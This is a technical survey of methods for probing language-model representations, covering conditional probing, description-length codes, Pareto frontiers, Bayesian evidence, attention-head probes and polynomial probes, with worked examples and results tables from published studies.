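Researchers often score a baseline, such as the model's input embeddings, and subtract it from the score of a deeper layer. Hewitt and colleagues describe a case where this fails. Suppose a layer keeps only information that the word alone doesn't determine, such as whether "walk" is a noun or a verb in a given sentence. Ambiguous words are fairly rare, so the layer would score below the embeddings and the difference would be negative, even though the layer contains the contextual information the researcher was looking for.

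Conditional probing gives the baseline to both probes. One probe reads the baseline *B* joined to the representation, and the other reads *B* joined to a vector of zeros. The difference between their cross-entropies estimates

I_V(*R* → *Z* | *B*) = H_V(*Z* | *B*) − H_V(*Z* | *B*, *R*).

In the same-sign example, if *a* is the baseline and *b* is the representation, subtracting their separate scores gives 0 for any V, because neither number predicts the label by itself. The conditional information is 1 bit if V includes probes that can multiply *a* and *b*, because *b* determines the label once *a* is known, but it is still 0 if V contains only linear probes.

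Hewitt and colleagues applied the method to ELMo with linear probes, using its embedding layer as the baseline. The table gives V-information in bits.

| Property | Layer 1, subtracted | Layer 2, subtracted | Layer 1, conditional | Layer 2, conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (17 tags) | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Dependency label | 0.99 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Named entities | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
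| Sentiment | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

Hewitt and Liang suspected that layer 1 leads on part of speech because it keeps more of the word's identity. Conditioning on the embeddings supports them, since it cuts the lead from 0.04 to 0.02 bits. Layer 1 still leads, however, whereas selectivity put layer 2 ahead. The sentiment row is a reason for some caution about such small gaps. A linear probe can ignore the baseline, so the conditional figure should never be lower than the subtracted one. For layer 1 on sentiment it is 0.01 bits lower, which must be due to errors in training or sampling.

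The effect was clearer in RoBERTa, a 12-layer relative of BERT. Subtraction made part-of-speech information seem to fade in the later layers. Conditional probing showed that only the information already available in the embeddings faded, while the information from context lasted much deeper into the network.

The result now depends on the baseline as well as on V, and embeddings are only one option. *How High Is 0.6?* asks the researcher to declare a set of simple inputs, and defines the floor as how well those inputs predict the property being probed. In the paper's re-reading of published probes, the floor for a user's age, gender, education and social status comes from a classifier that counts short word sequences in the conversation. This classifier reached 92 to 98% accuracy. The published probes on Llama-2-Chat reached 94 to 98%, which was within the classifier's margin of error. The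 role-played conversations had been written to reveal these attributes, so the probes' high scores are no evidence either way about what the model represents.

Probes that predict whether a statement is true did better. In two datasets that compare numbers, the wording alone predicted the label almost perfectly. But a word-counting classifier trained on those two datasets scored at chance on Spanish–English translations, where the published probes reached 97%. This kind of baseline can therefore account for a high score in some tests but not in others.

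A fixed baseline can also mislead when the data changes. The paper describes small transformers trained to combine the results of several simulated studies, which requires estimating how much the true effects vary between studies. When the test data came from a noisier setting, the conditional gain for one target fell from 0.58 to 0.31 (in units of R²). The headroom, the most that the full input could add to the baseline, also fell, from 0.62 to 0.33. The model still recovered about 95% of the headroom, so the smaller gain doesn't show that the representation deteriorated.

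### Sending the labels in as few bits as possible

V-information depends on the best function in a family, however hard that function is to find. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) also accounts for the difficulty of finding it. In its setup, Alice has the representations and their labels, Bob has only the representations, and Alice wants to send him the labels in as few bits as possible. If Bob also had the trained probe, each label would take −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability that the probe gives it. Because he doesn't, the total must also include the bits needed to convey the probe. A probe that has memorized thousands of words takes many bits to convey.

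In the online code, Alice and Bob agree beforehand on the probe's architecture, random seed and training procedure. Alice sends the first block of labels at the uniform rate of log₂ *K* bits per label, where *K* is the number of possible labels. They both train the same probe on that block, so Alice never has to send the probe itself, and she uses it to send the second block in fewer bits. Before each new block, they retrain on everything sent so far.

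Suppose there are 40 yes-or-no labels. The first 10 cost 1 bit each. A probe trained on those 10 sends the next 10 at an average of 0.5 bits, and a probe trained on 20 sends the last 20 at 0.2 bits:

10 × 1 + 10 × 0.5 + 20 × 0.2 = 19 bits

A uniform code would take 40 bits, so the compression is 40/19, or about 2.1. Voita and Titov also split the total into two parts. If a probe trained on all 40 labels would need 0.2 bits per label, the labels account for 8 of the 19 bits and learning the probe accounts for the other 11. The second part is smaller when the representation lets the probe learn from few examples.

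The variational code does send the probe, or rather a distribution over its weights. Alice and Bob first agree on a prior, α, for the weights. Training produces a new distribution, β, and the total is

KL(β ‖ α) + expected cross-entropy on the labels under β.

Encoding a weight takes no bits if training leaves it at the prior, and takes more bits the further training moves it from the prior and the more precisely training sets it. For example, let the prior for one weight be a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Setting the weight to 1 with a standard deviation of 0.1 takes 3.3 bits, while a standard deviation of 0.5 takes 1.2 bits. If the prior has a standard deviation of 10 instead, setting the weight to 1 with a standard deviation of 0.1 takes 5.9 bits. The prior used by Voita and Titov favors weights near zero, so training also removes hidden units that the probe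 doesn't need.

Both codes still depend on the choice of probe family. In the same-sign example, a linear probe never gets below 1 bit per label, so the online code for 40 labels takes about 40 bits or more. A multiplying probe could learn the rule from the first block, and the remaining labels would then take almost no bits, for a total of little more than 10. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025), which uses description-length probes, explicitly defines the shortest code relative to a class of models. Hewitt and colleagues also point out that a researcher has to pick a family for this method.

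### Code lengths on control tasks and random networks

Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's tagging experiment on ELMo, with real tags and with a random tag for each word. The probe was an MLP with two hidden layers of 1,000 units, a design Hewitt and Liang had found unselective. The table gives accuracy as a percentage and code length in kilobits.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy: real | Random | Variational code: real | Random | Online code: real | Random |
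|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | 93.7 | 96.3 | 163 | 267 | 173 | 302 |
| Layer 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 85 | 470 | 96 | 515 |
| Layer 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 103 | 612 | 115 | 717 |

With the embeddings, the probe was more accurate on random tags than on real ones, yet the random tags took about 1.7 times as many bits to encode. The probe could learn both tasks, but it needed many more examples or more complex weights for the random one. On layer 1, training with the variational code pruned the probe's two hidden layers to 55 and 35 units for real tags, and to 272 and 260 for random tags. Hewitt and Liang had found a suitable size by trying several, whereas this method sets the size during training.

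Voita and Titov then tried ten probe settings, with one or two hidden layers of 50 to 1,000 units. The online code for real tags on layer 1 stayed between 87 and 96 kilobits, and layer 1 had the shortest code for real tags in all ten. Accuracy was less dependable. In eight of the ten settings, the probe on the embeddings was more accurate on random tags than on real ones. Voita and Titov concluded that researchers using description length do not need to search for probe settings.

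That holds for the range they tested, but all ten probes were MLPs with the same training procedure. The codes for random tags on layer 1 also varied widely, from 477 to 790 kilobits, and the longest came from small probes. Code length was stable only when every probe in the comparison could easily learn the task. A linear probe on a property like agreement could be an extreme case of a probe that can't.

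Code length and selectivity also rank ELMo's layers differently for part-of-speech tagging. Selectivity is higher for layer 2, where word identity is harder to extract. On the real task, the code is shorter for layer 1, and word identity would shorten it if it helps the probe learn tags quickly.

In their second set of experiments, Voita and Titov compared ELMo with a version that kept its trained embeddings but had random matrices in the layers above. They used seven tasks, from tagging to deciding whether two expressions refer to the same thing. On layer 1, tagging accuracy differed only slightly, at 97.8% for the trained model and 95.7% for the random one, but the online codes were 192 and 294 kilobits. For labeling phrases, the codes were 570 and 1,081 kilobits. The trained model had the shorter online code on every task and layer.

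The one exception with the variational code was layer 2 on coreference, the task about expressions that refer to the same thing. The code took 56.8 kilobits for the trained model and 54.3 for the random one, although the trained model was more accurate. In the trained model, layer 1 had the shorter variational code for both named entities and relations between nouns, but layer 2 had the shorter online code for both. These differences were small, but they show that the choice of code can change the ranking of layers that are close.

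Even the random network compressed the part-of-speech labels to about 1/38 of the length of the uniform code, so high compression is not evidence that a model has learned grammar. *Probing Subphonemes in Morphology Models* (2025), which uses the online code to probe for features of speech sounds, rightly calls compression "a strictly relative metric". A probe may also produce a short code by learning rules about neighboring words from the labels, since a few such rules take few examples to learn and few bits to encode.

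Researchers still use these codes. One reason, given in *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations* (2025), is that accuracy depends heavily on probe settings. *Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction* (2026) combines the online code with random labels to study a time-series model. A selective probe should fail to compress the random labels, but this control cannot measure probe capacity if every example gets its own random label.

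### When more data changes the ranking

An online code adds up the probe's losses over a dataset of a particular size. Let A be the representation from the 19-bit example, and assume the probe's loss on it stays at 0.2 bits per label. Suppose a second representation, B, is harder to learn from at first but better in the end. The probe's loss on B is 1 bit per label for the first 10 labels, 0.9 for the next 10, and 0.05 after that.

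| Labels sent | Total for A, in bits | Total for B, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15 | 19 |
| 40 | 19 | 20 |
| 80 | 27 | 22 |

With the same model and probe, a researcher with 40 labels would find the property easier to extract from A, but one with 80 would find it easier to extract from B.

*Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* (Whitney, Song and colleagues, 2020) reports the same reversal in ELMo. It used the tagging task and probe settings from Voita and Titov. With 461 labeled words, the embeddings had the shortest code (885, against 1,009 for layer 1 and 1,018 for layer 2). With 474,838 words, layer 1 had the shortest (about 52,600, against 65,500 for layer 2 and 92,400 for the embeddings).

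They also give a theoretical case that extends the same-sign example. The label is the parity of some unknown subset of *d* bits, that is, whether an odd number of them are 1. One representation is the raw bits. The other is a single bit that usually equals the label, with random errors. The noisy bit is useful immediately, but more data doesn't make it more accurate. The raw bits are useless until the learner has seen about *d* suitable examples, after which it can find the subset exactly by solving a system of equations. The raw bits are therefore the better representation only when the dataset is large enough. A linear probe, however, would never learn the parity of two or more bits from the raw bits, no matter how many examples it had.

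Whitney and colleagues propose fixing the quality of the result instead of the size of the dataset. The researcher sets a tolerance, ε, for the average loss. The ε sample complexity is the number of examples that the probe needs to reach that loss. Surplus description length adds up the excess loss on the way there:

SDL = Σᵢ max(0, *L*(*i*) − ε),

where *L*(*i*) is the expected loss after training on *i* examples. Once the probe has reached the tolerance, further data adds nothing. If the dataset is too small to reach it, the method reports only a lower bound. With 461 words and a tolerance of 0.1, Whitney and colleagues got lower bounds for all three ELMo layers, and so no ranking. With the full dataset, the surplus was about 2,800 for layer 1 and 7,100 for layer 2, while the embeddings never reached the tolerance.

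The ranking of representations now depends on the tolerance, as it did before on the dataset size. For the two representations in the table, a tolerance of 0.2 bits gives A a surplus of 10 × 0.8 + 10 × 0.3 = 11 bits and B a surplus of 10 × 0.8 + 10 × 0.7 = 15 bits, so A is better. With a tolerance of 0.05 bits, B has a surplus of 18 bits and A's grows without limit because its loss never falls that low, so B is better. This is still an improvement, since a researcher can defend a target loss more easily than the accidental size of a dataset. The accuracy an application requires may determine the tolerance, but it is less obvious how to choose one when studying what a language model has learned. Whitney and colleagues suggest training a large model on the raw data and using its loss as the tolerance. They also want benchmarks to prescribe a standard probe, because their measures still depend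 on the probe's architecture and training procedure.

*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) removes the tolerance. It subtracts the final model's test loss, multiplied by the number of training examples, from the description length. If A and B end with test losses of 0.2 and 0.05 bits after 40 labels, their excess description lengths are 19 − 8 = 11 bits and 20 − 2 = 18 bits. Both terms come directly from a training run, but the result now measures how much the model absorbed from the labels. It is near zero both for a model that knew the answers from the start and for one that learned nothing from random labels. Donoway and colleagues devised it to study whether fine-tuning a language model brings out an existing ability or teaches a new one. A researcher using it to compare representations would need to report the final loss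 as well. Donoway and colleagues also state explicitly in their definition that the result depends on the starting weights and the training algorithm.

### Plotting accuracy against complexity

A description length combines accuracy and complexity into a single number of bits. In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) measure the two separately. They train many probes on each representation and plot each probe's accuracy against its complexity. A probe is Pareto optimal if no other probe is both simpler and more accurate. The optimal probes form the Pareto frontier, which shows the best accuracy available at each level of complexity.

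If one representation's frontier is higher everywhere, it wins whatever weight the researcher gives to simplicity. When frontiers cross, Pimentel and colleagues compare the areas beneath them, called the Pareto hypervolume. The area is finite only if the researcher sets a maximum complexity, and that maximum can decide the winner. Suppose representation A allows 60% accuracy from complexity 0.2 and 80% from 0.6, while B allows 70% and 75% at the same two points. Up to a complexity of 1, the areas are

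A: 0.4 × 0.60 + 0.4 × 0.80 = 0.56
B: 0.4 × 0.70 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.58

and B wins. Up to a complexity of 2, they are 1.36 and 1.33, and A wins. This is a good reason to follow the paper's advice to publish the curves along with the areas.

The researcher also has to define complexity. For linear probes, the paper uses two measures of the weight matrix. The rank is the number of independent directions in the representation that the probe uses. The nuclear norm is the sum of the matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly it stretches its input along different directions. A matrix with singular values 3 and 1 has rank 2 and nuclear norm 4. The other two measures are based on memorization and work for any architecture. One is the probe's training accuracy after the researcher shuffles the labels, and the other is its training accuracy after the researcher shuffles the words as well. Unlike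 in a control task, each occurrence of a word can get a different label, and accuracy is measured on the training set.

These measures can lead to different conclusions about the same probe. Multiplying every activation by 10 and dividing the probe's weights by 10 leaves its predictions and rank unchanged, but reduces its nuclear norm to a tenth. The nuclear norm therefore gives representations with large activations an advantage unrelated to the form of their information.

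If simplicity were all that mattered, one-hot vectors would be the best representation in the paper's tagging experiments. A very simple probe can't use much more than the word's identity, which is all that one-hot vectors contain. In Basque, Finnish and Turkish, one-hot and fastText vectors beat BERT on tagging at every level of the nuclear norm. Part of the advantage of one-hot vectors may come from how the probe's complexity was measured. For one-hot vectors, the researchers trained a vector for each word together with the probe, while they kept all other representations fixed. A penalty on the probe's weight matrix does not count the information added to those word vectors during training.

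Pimentel and colleagues blame the task more than the method. They found that looking up each word in a dictionary made from the training data gives the right tag 86% of the time in English. They therefore switched to dependency parsing, in which the probe has to identify which word each word in the sentence depends on. In this experiment, they measured a probe's complexity by its ability to memorize shuffled labels. The table gives the hypervolumes.

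| Representation | English | Finnish | Turkish | Marathi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| fastText | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.27 |
| Random vector per word | 0.39 | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| One-hot | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.20 |

BERT is well ahead in English and Finnish, as expected of a model that reads the whole sentence. It is slightly behind fastText in Marathi, which has by far the smallest treebank in the earlier experiments with these languages. FastText is barely ahead of random vectors in English. A harder task thus revealed the difference between BERT and the baselines more clearly than a refined measure of complexity did. Pimentel and colleagues call evaluating a probe's complexity "a very open problem" and acknowledge that the choice of measure will affect the findings.

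### Letting the data choose among probes

Bayesian statistics offers a way to choose a probe without a separate measure of complexity. Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2021), in *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias*, compute the evidence for each pair of a representation and a probe family. The evidence is the probability that the family gives to the observed labels, averaged over all its possible weights in proportion to their prior probability:

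p(labels | *R*, *P*) = ∫ p(labels | *R*, *w*) p(*w* | *P*) d*w*,

where *P* specifies the family and the prior. A family that is too simple gives the labels a low probability because none of its functions fit. A very flexible family also gives them a low probability, because it spreads its bets over many labelings that did not occur. Taking −log₂ of the evidence gives a code length, so the approach is closely related to Voita and Titov's.

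The same-sign example is small enough to work out by hand. Suppose the researcher sees each of the four inputs twice, with the correct labels. Consider three families without noise, each of which assigns equal prior probability to all its functions.

| Family | Functions | Evidence | Code length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign of *ab*, or its opposite | 2 | 1/2 | 1 bit |
| Any table from four inputs to two labels | 16 | 1/16 | 4 bits |
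| Every yes-or-no rule that a straight line can draw | 14 | 0 | infinite |

The evidence favors the multiplying family, although the table family fits equally well. A family that always answers 50% would need 8 bits. The multiplying family can be selected only if the researcher has thought to include it. If the researcher leaves it out, the evidence favors the table, and the researcher would conclude that the property has no simple relation to *a* and *b*.

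Immer and colleagues compared linear probes with MLPs of one or two hidden layers on 28 tasks, using the evidence to choose the architecture and weight penalty for each representation. Random vectors never beat trained ones. Linear probes were seldom best on tasks about single words or pairs of words, except with random vectors, for which the best probe predicts the most common class. The researchers take this to refute the idea that one should blindly choose linear probes for their simplicity. They also found that linear probes on BERT overfitted when the weight penalty was too small.

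When each representation was paired with its best probe, fastText still did better than BERT on some properties, including verb tense and every single-word task in Turkish. Immer and colleagues attribute the Turkish result to fastText's use of word fragments, which suits a language that builds words from many suffixes. BERT did better on dependency labels in every language.

Evidence favoring a linear probe does not always mean that a model encodes the answers linearly. The evidence favored linear probes for all representations on two difficult sentence tasks, answering yes-or-no questions about a passage and deciding whether one text implies another. But the trained representations scored little better than random vectors on these tasks, so the probes had probably learned to ignore their input and guess the majority class, for which a linear probe is the simplest choice.

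Immer and colleagues say that their approach, unlike Pareto probing, does not depend on a complexity measure. However, it does depend on the prior, which determines how much a flexible family of probes is penalized for spreading probability over many possible labelings. *Pareto Probing* makes the same objection to description length in general, arguing that a researcher can always adjust the prior to favor a particular kind of probe.

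A probe can be chosen from a fixed list, however, with almost no increase in code length. In *Evaluating Representations with Readout Model Switching*, Li, Bornschein and Hutter (2023) run several probes side by side and combine their predictions into one online code. The simplest combination starts with equal weight on *K* probes and shifts weight toward those that predict well. The resulting code is at most log₂ *K* bits longer than the best probe's. With one linear probe and one MLP, this adds at most 1 bit for the whole dataset, a negligible addition to the 96 kilobits for ELMo's first layer.

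Li and colleagues let the code switch between probes along the way, because a simple probe often predicts best early on and a larger one later. In their experiments on image models, switching gave much shorter codes than a fixed mixture. The researcher still has to choose the list of probes and set a prior for how often to switch. The total code length also measures what the whole list can extract, so a researcher who wants to know whether a linear probe is enough has to check which probes had the most weight at each stage.

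## Deriving the probe from the model itself

Every method so far requires the researcher to supply a probe family or a list of families to choose from. Some researchers have tried to derive the family from the model instead. One proposal is to copy the part of the model that takes the representation as input. Another is to keep only the families that still work after a change of coordinates that leaves the model's output unchanged. A third approach is to try to prove that the transformer architecture makes linear probes appropriate.

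### Copying the component that reads the vectors

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022), in *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle*, sort the advice on choosing a probe into four principles.

| Principle | What the probe should measure | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Linearity | How linearly separable the network has made a property | Linear |
| Maximum information | How much information the representation encodes | As complex as necessary |
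| Easy extraction | How easy the information is to extract | As simple as possible without losing accuracy |
| Architectural bottleneck | How much information a component of the model could use | A copy of that component |

Pimentel and coauthors trace the linearity principle to Alain and Bengio, the maximum-information principle to Pimentel's 2020 paper, and the easy-extraction principle to Hewitt and Liang. The architectural bottleneck principle is their own proposal.

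The argument for deriving the probe from the model is that a component can use only the information its architecture lets it extract. A probe with the same architecture and newly trained weights therefore estimates the most that the component could get from the vectors. In terms of V-information, V becomes the set of functions the component can compute, so the researcher no longer chooses it freely. Ivanova and colleagues had advised researchers to imitate whatever reads the representation next, and this principle specifies which family of probes does so.

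Deriving the probe from the model can produce a linear probe, as it does when the probe is a copy of a language model's output layer. At that layer, the principle leads to the same choice of probe as Alain and Bengio's. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* nevertheless lists the idea among the arguments for nonlinear probes.

### The attentional probe

Pimentel and colleagues tested the principle on attention heads, the components that let a transformer combine information from different words. For each word, a head computes how much weight to give every other word. If a transformer uses grammatical structure to combine this information, it could do so through these weights.

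For words *i* and *j* with vectors *r*ᵢ and *r*ⱼ, the head computes a score and turns the scores into weights with a softmax:

αᵢⱼ = (*Kr*ᵢ) · (*Qr*ⱼ)
*w*ᵢⱼ = exp(αᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(αᵢₖ)

*K* and *Q* are matrices that reduce each vector to 64 numbers. The attentional probe uses the same formula, but its *K* and *Q* start out random and are trained on sentences with annotated dependency trees. A dependency tree links every word except the root to the word it depends on. The probe treats the root as depending on an extra vector of zeros.

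A head produces weights rather than a tree, so the probe needs another step. It multiplies the weights along the links of a tree and divides by the total for all possible trees:

q(tree | *r*) = Π *w*ᵢⱼ over the links of the tree / the sum of the same product over all trees

English sentences in the data average 15 words, and a sentence of that length has 15¹⁴ possible trees, or about 29 quadrillion. The probe uses the matrix–tree theorem, a result from graph theory, to compute the total without listing every tree.

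In "they walk home", the root is "walk", and the other two words depend on it. Suppose the probe gives these weights, with each row showing where one word looks for the word it depends on:

| | they | walk | home | root |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| they | – | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| walk | 0.2 | – | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| home | 0.2 | 0.7 | – | 0.1 |

The correct tree scores 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.336. The scores of the nine possible trees add up to 0.516, and dividing by this total gives the correct tree a probability of 0.65, which takes 0.62 bits to encode. Without the division, it would take 1.57 bits. The division helps because it rules out answers that are not trees, such as two words that depend on each other. No attention head performs this step, so the probe is a copy of a head with a small parser attached. The baseline, a probe that sees only word positions, uses the same division, so part of the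 benefit cancels out when the two are compared.

The researchers probed multilingual BERT in English, Basque, Tamil and Turkish, and ALBERT and RoBERTa in English only. They estimated that English sentences contain 31.2 bits of information about their trees. The attentional probe extracted up to 28.0 bits from BERT (90% of the estimated total), 27.7 from ALBERT and 25.5 from RoBERTa. The maximum always came from a middle layer.

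The percentage is approximate. A researcher can calculate the entropy of part-of-speech tags from the frequency of each tag, but there are far too many trees to do the same for them. The figure of 31.2 bits therefore depends on two trained parsers, one given the vectors and the other given only positions. An error in either parser would change the figure.

The probe extracted much less from an untrained transformer than from a trained one. Limiting the probe to what an attention head can compute therefore reveals a difference that mutual information does not capture.

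A version of the probe with *K* = *Q* did worse, extracting at most 23 bits in English. When the two matrices are equal, the score from "they" to "walk" is the same as the score from "walk" to "they". Structural probes, an earlier method for finding syntax trees in vectors, have a similar symmetry. Real attention heads don't have to be symmetric, so those probes may have underestimated what a head could use. The details of the architecture therefore matter when choosing a probe, since both versions are simple but only the one that allows different matrices matches the attention head.

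### What a head could use and what it does use

Pimentel and colleagues also put the weights of BERT's own attention heads into the tree formula. None of the heads produced a close match to a syntax tree, and all were far less accurate than the attentional probe. BERT might still use syntax, with different heads tracking different grammatical relations. But the 28.0 bits were measured with a head whose *K* and *Q* were trained on annotated trees, whereas BERT's heads were trained to help predict missing words.

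The paper presents the result as an upper bound on the information the model uses, and leaves open how far below the bound the true figure lies. Strictly, the bound applies only to a single head, because several heads together, followed by an MLP, might extract more information than one head can.

The choice of component therefore matters. In BERT, a vector at a middle layer goes to several attention heads, and residual connections also carry it to the MLP block and later layers. A probe copied from BERT Base's MLP block would have 3,072 hidden units, about three times as many as Hewitt and Liang's default MLP probe, which was already very good at memorizing random labels. Copying all the remaining layers would produce a probe powerful enough to approach the maximum-information principle.

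Pimentel and colleagues explain why very large copies would be of little use. They divide a probe's test loss into four parts:

test loss = H(*A* | *R*) + restriction error + training error + sampling error

Here *A* is the tree and *R* the representation. The restriction error is what the probe loses because the researcher deliberately limits its architecture. The training error arises because training does not find the best function in the family. It should be small for a small probe, but for a probe the size of BERT it could easily exceed the restriction error, and the score would then mostly reflect how well training went. The principle is therefore most useful for small components, and a researcher still needs a reason to study one component rather than another.

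### Models with the same output

Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, start instead from the fact that two language models can produce the same next-token scores for every input even when their internal vectors are quite different. They argue that a probe meant to reveal something about the representation should not depend on which of the two models the researcher happened to train.

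Let *h*(*x*) be the vector that enters the output layer for input *x*, and let *U* be the matrix that turns it into scores. A star marks the second model. The basic theorem assumes that

*U h*(*x*) = *U*\* *h*\*(*x*) for every input *x*,

that both vectors have *d* dimensions, that both matrices have rank *d*, and that the first model's vectors span all *d* dimensions. Then there is exactly one invertible matrix *G* such that

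*h*\*(*x*) = *G h*(*x*) for every *x*.

The proof uses *d* tokens whose rows in *U* are linearly independent. The assumptions ensure that the same tokens have linearly independent rows in *U*\*, so their scores determine both *h*(*x*) and *h*\*(*x*). *G* is the composition of two linear maps, one from *h*(*x*) to the scores and one from the scores to *h*\*(*x*).

If the output layer also adds a constant, or bias, to each score, one model can shift all its vectors by a fixed amount *b* and change its biases to compensate. The relation then becomes the affine map *h*\*(*x*) = *G h*(*x*) + *b*. The result also holds if the two models agree only on probabilities, under a slightly stronger condition on the rows of *U*.

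*All or None* (2024) credits earlier papers with showing that models with the same next-token probabilities have linearly related representations, given sufficiently diverse data and equal dimensions. It then relaxes both conditions. Lee and Kondor add an argument from this symmetry to a choice of probe.

### Why the answer is polynomials

A probe family is affine-stable if every function that it can compute in one coordinate system is also available after an affine change of coordinates. The same-sign example shows how a family can fail this test. Replace *a* and *b* with *u* = *a* + *b* and *v* = *a* − *b*, which hold the same information. The product that solved the problem becomes

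*ab* = (*u*² − *v*²)/4.

A probe family that can multiply two different coordinates but cannot square one solves the problem when the coordinates are *a* and *b*, but fails when they are *u* and *v*. That failure would not be evidence of what the representation contains. A family that includes all squares and products succeeds with either pair.

Affine stability alone still allows the family of all continuous functions, so Lee and Kondor also require a probe to be shallow, which they define as belonging to a finite-dimensional linear space. The family then consists of all weighted sums of some finite list of functions. They prove that the only families meeting both requirements, apart from the one containing only zero, are the polynomials up to a fixed degree. Degree 0 gives constants, degree 1 gives linear probes, and degree 2 adds squares and products.

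With one coordinate, if the family contains *x*², it must also contain *x* and the constants, because shifting *x* by *t* gives *x*² + 2*tx* + *t*². Shifting *x* only multiplies e*ˣ* by a constant, but stretching *x* gives e²*ˣ*, e³*ˣ* and so on. No finite list of functions generates all of these, so the family cannot contain e*ˣ*. With several coordinates, if the family contains one term of the highest degree, it must contain all the others, because mixing the coordinates produces them.

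The theorem doesn't say which degree to use, and the probes grow quickly. For vectors with 512 numbers, a full degree-2 probe has 131,841 weights. With 768 numbers, Lee and Kondor could not train one within their computing budget. They mostly use a smaller, rank-1 version:

*s*(*h*) = α(*u*·*h* + *u*₀)(*v*·*h* + *v*₀) + *w*·*h* + *c*

It multiplies two linear scores and adds a linear probe. In the same-sign example, one score would pick out *a* and the other *b*. The attentional probe is closely related. Before the softmax, its score αᵢⱼ is a sum of up to 64 such products, each with one factor from each word, so it is also a degree-2 function.

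### The agreement experiment

Lee and Kondor tested degree-2 probes on whether a subject and a verb agree in number, using three Pythia language models. They trained 30 linear probes for simple properties such as part of speech, number and tense, and applied each one to both the subject and the verb, which gave 60 scores per pair. They then trained a second classifier, which they call a head, on these scores. The table gives the AUROC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random agreeing pair above a random disagreeing one. Guessing would give 0.5.

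| Model | Linear, on activations | Bilinear, on activations | Linear, on 60 scores | Full degree 2, on 60 scores | Rank-1 degree 2, on 60 scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 0.677 | 0.703 | 0.733 | 0.819 | 0.901 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.639 | 0.694 | 0.740 | 0.855 | 0.930 |
| Pythia 410M | 0.636 | 0.723 | 0.755 | 0.872 | 0.955 |

On the 60 scores, the rank-1 head beat the linear one by 16.8 to 20.0 points. The full degree-2 head overfitted, with an AUROC of at least 0.995 on its training data. The linear heads probably did better than chance because singular forms are more common than plural ones, so a plural anywhere in the pair suggests disagreement. A straight line similarly gets three of the four points right in the same-sign example.

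The large gain came from a head that takes other probes' scores as input. When the classifiers took the activations directly, multiplication added only about 3 to 9 points. That isn't a fair test of the theory either. In a related experiment, Lee and Kondor define their bilinear probe as multiplying each activation of the subject by the matching activation of the verb, so it depends on the coordinates, a dependence the theory is meant to eliminate.

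A bigger problem with treating the gain as a finding about the models is that Pythia never processed the subject and verb together. Each pair combined words from different sentences, to keep the classifier from recognizing sentences. Pythia therefore cannot have computed whether the two words agree, and the head does all the comparing. The experiment shows that grammatical number is available for each word and that comparing the number of two words takes multiplication, but it does not show that Pythia represents agreement in any form. Pythia could have computed each word's grammatical number, and on that task a linear probe did as well as a full degree-2 probe (91.9% against 91.7% balanced accuracy, which gives both classes equal weight).

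A similar problem affects the claim that the necessary degree depends on the task and not on the layer. Lee and Kondor gave Pythia models sentences stating whether A, B and C were true, and trained heads for five logical combinations. Detecting whether exactly one of A and B was true took degree 2 at every layer they tried. But these heads, too, received only the scores of linear probes for the individual statements. If a later layer had computed the answer and stored it in a separate direction, these heads could not have detected it, although a linear probe on the activations could have.

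### Does the symmetry justify the probe?

Lee and Kondor prove the symmetry only for the vectors that enter the output layer, but most researchers, including Lee and Kondor in their Pythia experiments, probe middle layers. Two models with the same output could have middle layers related by a nonlinear map, as long as later layers undid the difference. Lee and Kondor acknowledge that middle layers may have other symmetries, or only approximate ones.

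They also report evidence that a linear relation holds roughly at earlier layers. They trained linear probes about three-quarters of the way through Qwen-2.5-7B and fitted a linear map between its activations and those of Mistral-7B on the same unlabeled texts. A sentiment probe transferred almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.975 on Qwen and 0.972 on Mistral. A probe for attempts to get around a model's safety training dropped from 0.974 to 0.669. On a network with random weights, the transferred probes scored between 0.51 and 0.63. A linear map therefore preserves much, but not all, of what these probes detect, and a nonlinear map might preserve more.

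Real models never agree exactly, so Lee and Kondor also prove an approximate version of the theorem. If the two models' score vectors differ by at most ε in root mean square, a linear map can match their internal vectors to within ε/σ, where σ is the smallest singular value of the second model's output matrix. With ε = 0.1 and σ = 0.01, the theorem guarantees a match only to within 10. The bound is useful only when every direction in the second model's internal space has more than a slight effect on its scores.

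Even at the output layer, the full affine symmetry depends on biases. Many language models, including Pythia and Llama, have no biases there, so the symmetry includes linear maps of their vectors but not arbitrary shifts. The uniqueness result then fails, because the family of pure quadratics, with no linear terms or constants, is stable under every linear map but contains no linear probes.

The requirement that the family be a linear space is even more important. Take an MLP probe with 64 hidden units. After an affine change of coordinates, its first layer computes

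*W*₁(*Gh* + *b*) + *c*₁ = (*W*₁*G*)*h* + (*W*₁*b* + *c*₁),

which is another first layer of the same size. The family of all MLPs with 64 hidden units is therefore affine-stable. It fails the test only because adding two such MLPs generally takes 128 hidden units, so the family isn't closed under addition. Lee and Kondor want a linear space because it limits the probe's capacity, but a fixed number of hidden units limits capacity as well.

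Their own family of rank-1 probes isn't a linear space either, because the sum of two rank-1 probes generally has rank 2. Its advantages are that it is small and affine-stable, but the same is true of a small MLP, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

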